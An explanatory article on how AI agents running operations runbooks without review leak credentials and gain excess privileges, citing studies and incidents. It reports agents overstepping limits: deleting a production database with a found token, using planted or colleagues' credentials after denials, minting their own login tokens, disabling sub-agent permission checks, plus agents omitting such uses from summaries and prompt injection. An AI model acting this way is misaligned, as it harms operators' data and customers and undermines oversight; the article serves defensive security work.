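# Credential exposure and privilege creep when AI agents run operations runbooks without human review

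## What runbooks, AI agents and credentials are

A runbook is a written procedure for a recurring operations task, such as restarting a service that has stopped responding, adding machines when traffic rises, or working through an outage. Companies that run online services keep runbooks, and usually a person or a script follows them. Some companies now give them to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses a command, runs it through a tool, reads the result and chooses again. An agent needs passwords, keys and permissions to do this on live systems, and in some set-ups nobody approves each command before it runs. Secrets can then end up where the wrong people or programs can read them, and the agent's permissions can gradually grow beyond what its work requires.

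### Runbooks, written and scripted

AWS's *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023), guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, defines a runbook as a documented process for achieving a specific outcome. The simplest runbook is a checklist. AWS's template has fields for the tools used, any special permissions and the person to call if something goes wrong, followed by numbered steps. A runbook that follows this template therefore lists the special permissions the procedure needs, even if only people will read it.

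AWS uses "playbook" for a guide to finding the cause of a problem and "runbook" for the procedure that fixes it. Teams do not always follow this distinction. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) describe a software team whose runbook held design notes, repair procedures and a diagnostic page for every automated alarm. It had 57 files and about 61,000 words when their study began. They point out that no runbook, even one this large, can list every variable in an incident and every way of resolving it. The engineer on call uses judgment to fill the gaps.

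A script has no judgment, so its author has to decide everything beforehand. AWS's *Systems Manager Automation actions reference* describes one widely available tool, in which the runbook is a structured file that lists steps. Each step names one action from a fixed catalogue, its inputs and what should happen if it fails. By default, a step is tried once and a failure ends the run. A branch step can send the run down one of several paths that the author wrote in advance. An approval step pauses the run until named people accept or reject it, and by default waits up to seven days.

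One example in the reference is a thirteen-step script that replaces a server's boot disk with a new one built from the latest snapshot. The script looks up the server and its disk, then looks for the newest snapshot and stops if none exists. Otherwise it builds the new disk, shuts the server down, swaps the disks, and starts the server again, checking that each change took effect. The script runs with the permissions of a cloud role, which is a named set of permissions that a program can take on. If nobody specifies a role, it uses the permissions from the account of the person who started it.

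Anyone can tell from the file what that role must allow. The disk-replacement script makes eight kinds of request, three that look up information and five that make changes, so an administrator can grant those eight and refuse the rest.

### What changes when a model chooses the commands

An agent receives the runbook as text. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The loop starts with an event, such as a message, a scheduled trigger or an alert. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, then assembles the context, meaning all the text the model can currently read: its instructions, descriptions of the tools it may use, stored notes, and the event itself. If the model outputs a tool call, which is a request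 to run a command or use an outside service, the harness executes it, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its limit on steps.

Many agents also have "skills", files that describe how to do a particular job. Pirch and colleagues warn that people often mistake a skill for a precise workflow. The model decides at run time which tools to call, and the same skill can produce different calls when the surrounding text, the model or the task differs. They write about general-purpose assistants, but a runbook in an operations agent's context works in much the same way, guiding the model without guaranteeing that it follows the steps.

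This looseness is what makes agents attractive. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a fixed pipeline, which takes the same path through every incident, with an operational agent, which picks its next step from the evidence so far. The agent might look up request timings after detecting a delay, check whether someone has just released new code, or stop and call a person. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), a paper by Google engineers on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running, similarly argues that Google's systems have become too complex for deterministic automation to handle fully. The drawback is that administrators can no longer tell from the runbook which permissions are necessary. They have to guess which commands the agent may need, and if they allow too few, it gets stuck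 in the middle of an outage.

Microsoft reports that a single incident handled by its operations agent for the Azure cloud can involve hundreds of tool calls, that the agent may revise its plan after any one of them, and that three separate tools may all lead to the same result. This overlap matters for access control because a rule against one command doesn't block other ways of doing the same thing. If a company forbids its agent to restart a service with the usual command-line program, the agent may still be able to send the identical request with a general-purpose web client, or start a deployment job that restarts the service as a side effect.

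The agent also reads text written by outsiders. Logs record what strangers typed into web forms, and the agent in D'Antonio and Xie's study read support tickets with a free-text description field that customers could fill in. A script can copy a hostile sentence from a log into a report without acting on it, but a language model may follow it, because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK National Cyber Security Centre writes that the technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two". Planting instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection.

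Agents that can act freely in production are still uncommon in the research literature. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only gave advice, six could investigate but not make changes, and two could make changes within tight limits. D'Antonio and Xie's agent worked on 232 production incidents over 17 weeks. It posted its first assessment after a median of 36 seconds and left the decisions to the engineers. Companies are moving toward more autonomy. Google's scale of autonomy levels includes agents that act on well-defined problems without prior approval. Microsoft still requires a person to approve every change, but is building a system to let low-risk changes proceed without that approval.

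### Credentials

A credential is anything that proves identity or permission to a system, and its confidential value is called the secret. Operations work involves several kinds of credentials, and the consequences of copying one depend on its kind.

An API key is a long string that a program sends to a service with its requests. It commonly stays valid until someone replaces it. A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it, with no further proof of identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classes static API keys as bearer secrets because the service cannot tell the intended agent from an intruder with the same string.

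OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let one application access their account on another. It gives the application an access token, which typically lasts minutes or hours, and often a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire. A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token because it can provide access for longer.

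A program allowed to assume a cloud role receives temporary keys, because the role has no password. On a cloud server, the program can usually fetch these keys from a local network address. Any other program on that server can fetch them too, unless someone has blocked access to that address. Kubernetes, which runs and supervises copies of programs across a group of machines (a cluster), gives software inside the cluster a similar identity called a service account. By default, Kubernetes puts a token for that account in a file that the running program can read.

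Administrators log in to individual servers with SSH keys, which come in pairs. The server stores the public key, and the client proves that it has the private key without sending it, so a recording of the connection does not reveal the private key. But a copy of the private key file works as well as the original unless a passphrase protects it.

All of these serve authentication, which is separate from authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial paper that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. It defines authorizing as granting that party access to certain information. A service can verify exactly which agent is calling and still have good reason to refuse the request. Surapani and colleagues add that, for agents, a model's decision to call a tool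 is a proposal and authorizes nothing. Another component has to check it against what the person behind the task actually delegated.

### Scope, least privilege and the confused deputy

A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources for which it is valid. Scopes are often coarser than tasks. Surapani and colleagues give the example of the OAuth scope `email.send`, which covers sending mail but doesn't specify the permitted recipients or the reason for writing. Kubernetes has no separate permission to restart a deployment, its term for a program and the set of identical copies that should be running. The standard restart command edits a timestamp in the deployment's description, and the ordinary permission to edit that description also covers the line that determines which program runs. An agent that has permission to restart checkout can therefore also replace it with a different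 program.

The usual standard for judging scope is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) lists it as one of eight design principles. The principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also helps investigators, who have fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege if fewer programs have it.

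Ambient authority, by contrast, is permission that a program has merely because of where it runs, without asking for it, like the role that every process on a cloud server can use. Papapanagiotou and colleagues prohibit it for agents at Google. An agent there must not run on its developers' standing credentials, which are permissions that stay in force between tasks. It must have its own identity and receive access on demand. They want to prevent a single bad prompt from bringing down Google's serving infrastructure worldwide.

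*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example of how such authority goes wrong. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates source code) that kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. Staff therefore gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

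Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who had invoked it, and could not indicate which one it was using. A program with broad authority is therefore called a confused deputy when someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. He thought checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and there would be others later. He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would then have given the compiler a ticket for the output file, but could not have given it one for the billing records.

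An agent can be misdirected by anything in its context, whereas Hardy's compiler could be misdirected only through a file name. The NCSC therefore advises designers to treat prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

### Exposure, creep and misuse

Discussions of agent security tend to run together three problems that have different remedies.

Credential exposure occurs when a person or system obtains a secret it should not have. For instance, Microsoft's agent found a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its investigation write-up and stored it in memory with a reminder to leave it alone. The remedy is to replace the credential and find the copies.

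Privilege creep is the gradual growth of an identity's permissions beyond what its current work needs. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that a company approves to read a calendar and that later gains access to email, files or payments, with no new code and no fresh review. Creep is easy to miss because no secret has leaked and nothing has broken, but it makes any later mistake more damaging. Changing the agent's password leaves the extra permissions in place, so somebody has to remove them.

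Misuse of valid authority means using a legitimately held credential to take the wrong action. On another occasion, Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after some of the required safety checks had become unavailable, relying on a similar case in its memory. It had permission to shut the machine down. A confused deputy also misuses valid authority, but at an outsider's prompting. Storing secrets carefully does not prevent misuse, and least privilege only limits its extent, because an agent allowed to restart a service can still restart it at the wrong time.

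### An invented example: restoring the checkout service

Suppose an online shop runs its checkout program on Kubernetes. One night checkout slows down, and the monitoring service raises an alert that starts an agent. The harness loads a five-step runbook titled "restore the checkout service". The table lists the credential each step needs and the narrowest scope that would still let the agent do the work.

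| Step | Credential | Narrowest useful scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the alert | API key for the monitoring service | Read checkout's alerts |
| 2. Read logs and configuration | Cloud role for the log store; Kubernetes service account token for the configuration | Read checkout's logs and settings |
| 3. Restart the deployment | Kubernetes service account token | Edit the checkout deployment |
| 4. Add capacity if latency persists | Kubernetes service account token for more copies of the program; cloud role if the cluster needs more machines | Change the number of checkout copies; enlarge one group of machines |
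| 5. Post a summary to the incident channel | OAuth access token for the chat service, with a refresh token behind it | Post messages in one channel |

The harness also needs an API key from the company that supplies the model, a credential the runbook doesn't mention. The runbook's steps don't require an SSH key, but they would if the shop ran checkout on a single server and one of the steps was to log in to it.

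The shop could issue these credentials separately, each with the scope in the right-hand column. In an afternoon, it could instead create one service account and one cloud role broad enough for all the Kubernetes and cloud work, and attach them to the machine where the agent runs. The agent would then have permission to change checkout even while it was only reading logs.

Zhao and colleagues describe a fault that would test either arrangement. A new release of a payment service stores objects in memory and never discards them. Payments slow down, checkout retries its calls, and the retries add traffic until customers notice. Restarting a program relieves the symptom temporarily, but fixing the fault requires rolling back the payment release. If the invented shop has this fault, restarting checkout helps only briefly at best, and running extra copies of it may send even more retries to the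 payment service. None of the narrow credentials in the table lets the agent access the payment service. The agent can report this in its summary and leave the rollback to a person, or it can look for another way to gain access, starting with any passwords in the configuration it read at step 2.

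## How agents acquire and reuse credentials

An agent can get credentials from passwords left in configuration files, from the people who deploy it, and from the machine it runs on. Sometimes it also obtains new ones itself. Each route leaves different traces for an operator to look for.

### Credentials the operator hands over

Before the first run, someone creates an API key or a service account for the agent and puts it in the harness's settings. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes static credentials, which last as long as the agent is in use, from time-limited tokens. Static credentials are common, including in the MCP servers through which many agents connect to outside tools. These servers are small programs that offer tools in a standard format, the Model Context Protocol. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source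 MCP servers, which found that 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

Credentials assigned to an agent at deployment are the easiest to account for. They appear in the deployment settings, and the service logs their requests under an identity created for the agent. If an engineer in a hurry lends the agent a personal key instead, the service can no longer tell the agent's actions from the engineer's. A sign of this is an employee's account that makes several requests a second or is active overnight while its owner is asleep.

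### Credentials inherited from the host

An agent running on a server or laptop can usually read what other programs there can read, so it doesn't have to break into anything to get credentials. Passwords are often stored in configuration files or in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and passes to any program it launches. On a cloud server, the agent can also fetch temporary keys for the server's assigned role from the metadata service, which it reaches at a local address.

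Microsoft's Azure operations agent at first kept the harness, the commands the model wrote and the credentials on one machine, a layout borrowed from coding assistants. Any command the model wrote could often get the platform's own secrets by reading a single file. This layout is more tolerable for an assistant with a programmer watching than for an agent that runs alone.

Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all the environment variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. The account relies on a security vendor's data, but the behaviour is plausible because printing the whole environment is a normal way to debug a missing setting.

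An operator would see this in the record of tool calls as a command that prints every variable or a request to the metadata address during a step that needs neither. Without such a record, the cloud provider's log may still show that the server's role was used to make a kind of request that no program on that server normally makes.

### Credentials found while reading something else

Investigating an incident means reading logs, settings, code and database tables, and people leave secrets in all of them. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which sets out the model's safety tests, describes a simulation close to runbook work. A user asked the model to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. The model looked in the running service's settings, found its secret token and used it to read Slack messages as the service. Nobody had given the model permission to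 extract the token.

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) planted an administrator's password in an application table and gave agents ordinary database jobs under restricted permissions. The agents saw the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those, mostly after the database had denied them an operation. Usually they were trying to change the structure of a table, which their own account could not do. The agents ran on models small enough for a local machine, so the rate is weak evidence of how the largest commercial models would behave.

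Operators can detect misuse by checking whether a credential's use matches its purpose. For example, a token created for one job may appear in requests for another, or in requests from a machine that has never used it before. Operators can also plant a fake credential that no legitimate program needs and treat any attempt to use it as a warning.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used a token it had found to delete PocketOS's production database. PocketOS's founder and its hosting company, Railway, each published an account of the incident.

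The first account came from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He reports that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume (a storage disk), and searched for a token that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the production volume with a single request, which required no confirmation and, by his account, took nine seconds.

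Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so Crane also lost those. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

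*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's API treated the agent's request like any other authenticated request. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway offers. Abdelwahab concedes that the screens for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. He also concedes that deletion through the API took effect immediately, although the same action in Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

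The two companies disagree about scopes. Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, while Railway lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project. Crane wanted tokens limited to particular actions, so that a token for managing domains could do nothing else. Railway's description of its workspace and project tokens mentions no such limit.

PocketOS and Railway also differ on the backups, and Railway was better informed. It keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups, and it says the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the interface. Railway recovered the database, and by 30 April both sides said the data was back, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Earlier coverage, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes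 data*, ends with PocketOS working from the three-month-old backup. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

The evidence for why the agent deleted the volume is much weaker. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote, in what newspapers called a confession, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and should have asked first. A language model generates such an explanation afterwards, so the text can be plausible without accurately recording how the model chose the command. Railway can establish from its logs which token deleted which volume, but not whether the agent chose the command on the assumption that the volume belonged to staging.

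### Credentials the agent obtains for itself

In an early test of how Microsoft's Azure agent proposes code changes on GitHub, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The harness was supposed to fetch the agent's credentials and decide how much authority came with them. But the agent could read the harness's source code, because both were on the same file system, and learned from it how to log in. It started a new login itself, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the new access and refresh tokens to disk for later use.

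No attacker was involved, and a person approved the login. The approval was a weak safeguard because login prompts look routine, and the person completing one cannot easily tell whether the harness or the agent requested it.

The trace is a new token or login grant in the identity provider's log with no matching request in the harness's log, so someone has to compare the two to notice it. Cruder attempts are easier to spot. In the one task that Kaya and colleagues designed to tempt agents with the planted password, the agents never found it. In 127 of 288 trials they instead guessed at administrator accounts, and the database rejected every attempt. A burst of failed logins like that should trigger an ordinary security alert.

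### How credentials carry over into later tasks

However an agent receives a credential, it may keep it, most simply by writing it to a file. *SNARE* (2026) tested coding agents on harmless jobs and found that, in a data migration, all four pairings of agent and model copied production credentials into files on disk, when they could have referred to the environment variables by name. An agent running a later task on the same machine can then find the copy while reading files for another purpose.

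Agents also move secrets between machines. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, describes a case in which a user asked the model to keep a job running on a remote computer. The job could not read its files in cloud storage, so the model searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the remote computer, and restarted the job. The user had not authorized the copying.

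An agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, is harder to clean up than a disk. Microsoft's agent memorized a customer's secret, which also reached its sub-agents, the agents it starts to do parts of its work.

Shared memory can also expose one user's credentials to an agent working for another. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested this with a memory built from 763 past logins by 99 simulated users of shopping, mail and payment apps. When an agent worked for one user, the five notes it retrieved included someone else's credential for 84.7% of the apps it needed. Agents seldom used these credentials. When the notes were written as accounts of earlier sessions, one model did not use another person's login in any of 60 runs.

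The result changed when the researchers removed the user's own credential for one app and left only someone else's, worded as if it belonged to the user. Each of the seven models used it in at least 28 of 35 runs. In one run, a model bought earbuds with another person's saved card and passed every automated check of task completion. When the researchers restored the user's own credential alongside the other one, one model's misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to one, and another's fell to none.

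Labeling each memory note with the name of the credential's owner helped almost as much. In paired runs that differed only in this label, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to one. A wrong name brought back much of the misuse, so the name has to come from the login system, not the agent's guess. The paper by So and colleagues presents labels as a second layer behind access control, which is sensible because a label has no effect if the model ignores it.

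Sub-agents can have fewer restrictions than the agent that started them. Anthropic's system card for its Mythos 5.1 model reports very rare cases of the model launching sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and other cases in which it overstated what the user had authorized. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. An operator can look for reuse by comparing the time a task ended with the last use of its credentials. If a service accepts a request on Thursday with a token from a job that finished on Tuesday, the token was kept somewhere after the job ended.

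### Why a failed login is a common trigger

An expired token led to the GitHub login, and the PocketOS deletion followed a credential mismatch. Most uses of the planted password came after the database refused a request. The agent's loop helps explain this, because a failed step that would stop a scripted runbook only leads the model to choose another action. An authentication error also indicates that a valid credential is needed, and if the model has recently read one, trying it is an obvious next step toward finishing the task.

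OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to the model's eagerness to complete the task, combined with a tendency to assume that an action is allowed unless somebody has clearly forbidden it. It suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, overstepped more often than the previous model partly because it was more persistent. Companies want persistence from an agent working on an outage, so this habit will be hard to train away without making the agent less useful.

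In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs and simulated ordinary errors (missing files, refused permissions and unavailable web pages), with no attacker involved. Of 2,000 runs with errors, 64.9% included unsafe behaviour of at least medium severity, and in half of those cases the agent did not report it to the user. The definition of unsafe behaviour is broad enough to include excessive web searching, so the figure is not a rate of credential misuse.

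In a closer scenario, a user asked an agent to summarize a file it lacked permission to read, on a machine where any program could take administrator rights without a password. Agents running GPT-5 escalated their privileges in 22 of 72 runs. One harness, Magentic-One, accounted for 14 of those 22 escalations but only 18 of the 72 runs, so the software around the model clearly matters too.

Agents can also misuse credentials without meeting an obstacle. Microsoft's agent memorized the customer's secret when nothing was blocking it, and OpenAI mentions no obstacle in the case of the Slack token. Experiments that begin with a refusal don't measure how often agents misuse credentials when everything works.

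### How often agents use credentials they were not given

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, come closest to measuring the PocketOS situation. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model continue each one by playing the user and the computer. In the test scenario, the user asks the agent to submit a code change, but the service rejects the agent's token, and a colleague's valid credential sits in a nearby file. The three recent models tested used the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of sessions.

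DeepSeek V4 Pro switched to a colleague's account most often. In one run, it noted that switching might be risky and did it anyway. When the simulated user objected to seeing the colleague's name on the change, the model used the colleague's account again to withdraw it.

These rates are probably too low for agents that see such a credential, because the hundred sessions include several in which the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. Kaya and colleagues' figures give a rate of 23% for trials in which the agent saw the password, though the models were much weaker.

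An agent's own summary is a poor way to catch its use of credentials it has found. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared coding agents and recorded nine uses of a found credential against a mock service. All nine came from the OpenCode agent with a DeepSeek model, and its final message left out three of them.

The largest sample comes from OpenAI, which took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra regenerate it with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour of any kind 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accordingly describes Astra as better at staying within its authorized scope, but the monitoring model flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. A company that switches to a better-behaved model therefore can't assume that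 the new model will search for credentials less often.

Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is a rate of 0.063%, so a company running a thousand such tasks a day would see a serious flag every day or two. This estimate is rough because OpenAI cautions that its internal tasks differ from its customers' work.

### The model's judgement or the environment

Suppose the agent's Kubernetes token in the invented shop expires just before step 3, and the configuration it read at step 2 contains a password for the company's deployment system. The agent uses the password to restart checkout. One could argue that the agent showed bad judgement, since a careful engineer would have reported the expired token and waited, and also that the password should never have been in a file the agent had to read.

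There is good evidence that a model's judgement affects whether it uses a credential it finds. In the database experiment, one model used the planted password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and another in 4 of 34. Instructions also affect some models. In a second test, Lim and Neo's agents had to edit a file that someone had locked against changes, and each of the three models got around the lock in at least 87 of 100 sessions. When the researchers added a written rule against doing so, two of the models stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

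Crane says his project's configuration also contained explicit safety rules, and after the deletion the model quoted one against destructive commands. Microsoft concludes from its own incidents that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, and that rules in a prompt cannot guarantee otherwise. Railway followed the same logic when it added a delay to API deletions, which protects the data regardless of which model sends the request or why.

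The environment is a better place for operators to start than the model, which they can't retrain. A staging-only token or a 48-hour delay would have prevented the loss at PocketOS even if the agent had made the same choices. Even a misuse rate of one in a hundred is too high for an agent that works every night.

Removing stray credentials is not enough if the agent can issue itself new ones. Microsoft's agent did this, so Microsoft moved authentication to a separate system that the agent cannot read or change. Even then, security depends partly on the agent's judgement, because a legitimate command can return a password in its output, and an agent reading logs during an outage will sometimes see a secret that nobody knew was there.

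## How credentials leak during routine operations

An agent can expose a password just by reading a file that contains it, because the harness copies whatever the model reads and other systems copy it again. Many of those systems are designed to keep text for a long time and make it easy to search.

### Five stages, from introduction to persistence

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) breaks a leak into five stages. The first is introduction, when a reusable secret enters something the agent will read, such as a chat message, a source file or the settings of an MCP server. During propagation, the secret spreads into the model's context, the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages. A trigger then causes the agent to disclose or misuse the secret. The trigger may be a planted instruction, a malicious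 reply from a tool, or an ordinary mistake by the model.

In the execution stage, a service accepts the secret and carries out any request the secret authorizes. The secret may authorize far more than its owner intended, as the PocketOS token did. The last stage, persistence, applies to long-lived bearer tokens. Someone who has copied one can keep using it from another machine after the agent's session ends.

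A leak does not have to pass through every stage. If an engineer finds a password while searching the logs, it has already leaked, even though nothing triggered the agent. The chain is mainly useful for deciding where to intervene. Kenney and colleagues argue that designers can eliminate introduction and propagation by keeping reusable credentials out of the model's context and off the machine where its commands run. This does not make execution safe, because an agent without the secret can still request a destructive action that its permissions allow.

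The researchers work for Corvic, whose credential vault they tested. Their argument is stronger for credentials that an operator supplies than for ones that people have left unsecured.

The security company GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, a 34% rise, and found that AI-assisted changes leaked them at about twice the human rate, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). Kenney and colleagues give GitGuardian's total for 2024 as 23.8 million, which would make the rise only about 22%, so GitGuardian has probably changed how it counts. Kenney and colleagues also warn that such counts depend on what the detectors recognize and do not show whether a secret still worked.

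### One password in the invented checkout run

Suppose the invented shop's checkout configuration includes a connection string, a line with the database's address, user name and password. At step 2 of the runbook, the agent prints the configuration to look for a wrong setting. The command is sensible, and the agent has permission to read checkout's settings. Later, the agent starts a sub-agent to look for slow database queries, saves a note for future incidents, and posts its summary.

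| Copy | How the password gets there | Who or what could read it later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool output | The harness saves the result of the command | Anyone with access to the agent's machine |
| 2. Context | The harness adds the result to the text the model reads | The model, and the company that supplies it |
| 3. Trace log | The harness records the run for debugging | Engineers who can search the logging service |
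| 4. Sub-agent's context | The agent includes the connection string in its instructions | The sub-agent and the tools it calls |
| 5. Agent memory | The agent notes how checkout connects to the database | Later runs, perhaps for other users |
| 6. Incident summary | The agent quotes the setting as evidence | Everyone in the channel, including people who join later |

That makes six copies besides the original, and the number could easily be higher. The harness normally sends the whole context with every call to the model. If the agent makes 20 more calls after step 2, the harness sends the password to the model's supplier 20 times, and a log that records full requests will contain 20 copies. The sub-agent also produces its own tool output and trace log.

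The shop can't easily check what happens to the text once it reaches the supplier. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts seeded with unique web addresses and decoy credentials. The newsletter BagheeraAltered reported in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (2026) that outsiders visited the addresses and used the decoy Amazon cloud credentials. Dragos reported evidence that attackers had compromised some providers and that companies reselling access to models had read customers' prompts without authorization. The risk therefore depends heavily on which company runs the model and who else handles the request along the way.

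The copies also undermine the narrow scopes the shop chose. The shop gave the agent permission to read settings, but one of those settings was a password, so the agent can now also log in to the database. The database will treat such a login as coming from the checkout program.

Changing the password makes all the copies useless at once, which is much easier than finding and deleting them. But checkout needs the new password too, so somebody has to update its configuration and restart it, and few teams will want to do that during an outage. Changing the password also doesn't show whether anyone used the old one. To investigate, the shop needs a list of where the password was copied and who could read it there.

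### Skills that print secrets

The best measurement of this kind of leak concerns agents' skill files, which often come with scripts. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a 12 February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a large public marketplace.

The researchers first searched the sample for words and patterns associated with credentials, then analyzed whether the code passed a credential to something risky, such as a print command or a network request. This left 3,156 candidate skills. They ran each one with a coding agent in an isolated container, supplying fake credentials through environment variables, configuration files and program arguments. Every fake credential contained a unique marker, so they could tell which skill had leaked it.

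Each skill ran three times with a normal request and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in material it had to read. The researchers flagged a skill if it showed signs of leaking in at least two normal runs or one hostile run. Three reviewers then compared the behavior of the 1,427 flagged skills with their descriptions. They cleared 907, many of which had only sent a key to the service it belonged to. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 security issues. The reviewers judged 437 of these skills careless and 83 malicious.

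The careless skills accounted for 1,371 issues, and in 1,007 of those (73.5%), the script printed sensitive information to the console or returned it in other output. Programmers often do this to check that a login works. Nobody else sees the token on the programmer's own screen, but an agent's harness captures everything a command prints so that the model can tell what the command did. If the print statement is left in the script, the token enters the model's context, and anyone who can talk to the agent can ask for it. One skill for Google's office software printed both its access token and its refresh token.

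A company's older restart scripts may well contain similar lines, since whoever wrote them expected only an engineer at a terminal to see the output. Deleting those lines is one of the easier precautions before handing a runbook to an agent.

Other carelessly written skills passed secrets as command-line arguments, which other programs on the same machine can often read. One wrote a private signing key to a shared temporary folder. Code scanners miss many such problems because 76.3% of the affected skills leaked through a combination of code and written instructions. For instance, the instructions may tell the agent to pass a user's key to a function, and only the code shows that the function sends it somewhere else.

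The paper reports that 89.6% of the affected skills are exploitable in normal use, but it counts a credential as exploitable once it appears in the skill's output. A thief would still need to question the agent or read its logs. The figure must also include many of the 237 skills that leaked reliably only when the researchers planted a hostile instruction. In 68 skills, the code sent credentials straight to an attacker, which is much more serious. The sample also gives a skill that nobody installs the same weight as a popular one, so the 3.1% does not measure how often users encounter a leak.

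### Copies that survive a deletion

Chen and colleagues also found 107 skills with credentials written directly into their files. About 72% of these showed signs of AI assistance in their development history. The researchers take this as evidence that coding assistants spread the practice, but it is hard to tell whether they do without knowing how many of the other skills had AI help.

Chen and colleagues reported the exposed credentials, and the developers removed most of them. However, credentials removed from 107 original projects were still present in more than 50 independent forks. A fork is a separate copy of a GitHub project under another account, and later deletions in the original do not change it. Old versions stored in the original project's history usually contain the credentials too. Developers can disable every copy of a key only by cancelling it at the service that issued it.

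Safety features can also copy credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs an unfamiliar command, and the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the program then saves this approval in a settings file in the project folder. The security company Lakera reports that the file contains the exact command, including any API key in it, so a programmer who later publishes the folder exposes the key.

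TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security company Lakera searched about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Lakera found 428 packages with a Claude Code settings file, and 30 of them contained live credentials. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that another security company, Apiiro, later searched public GitHub projects and found 1,122 secrets in such files. Apiiro found another 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings and saved conversations with agents. Anyone who adds an approval prompt to an operations agent should check what the prompt saves.

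### Leaks without an attacker

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent leaked information in two incidents that involved no attacker. In one, it found a credential in a customer's code repository and saved it to memory with a note against using it.

Microsoft observes that the note came too late, because an instruction about future use could not remove a secret already in the model's context. No procedure for replacing credentials covered the agent's memory or its investigation summaries. The agent could have warned the customer just as well by recording the file and line number without the secret.

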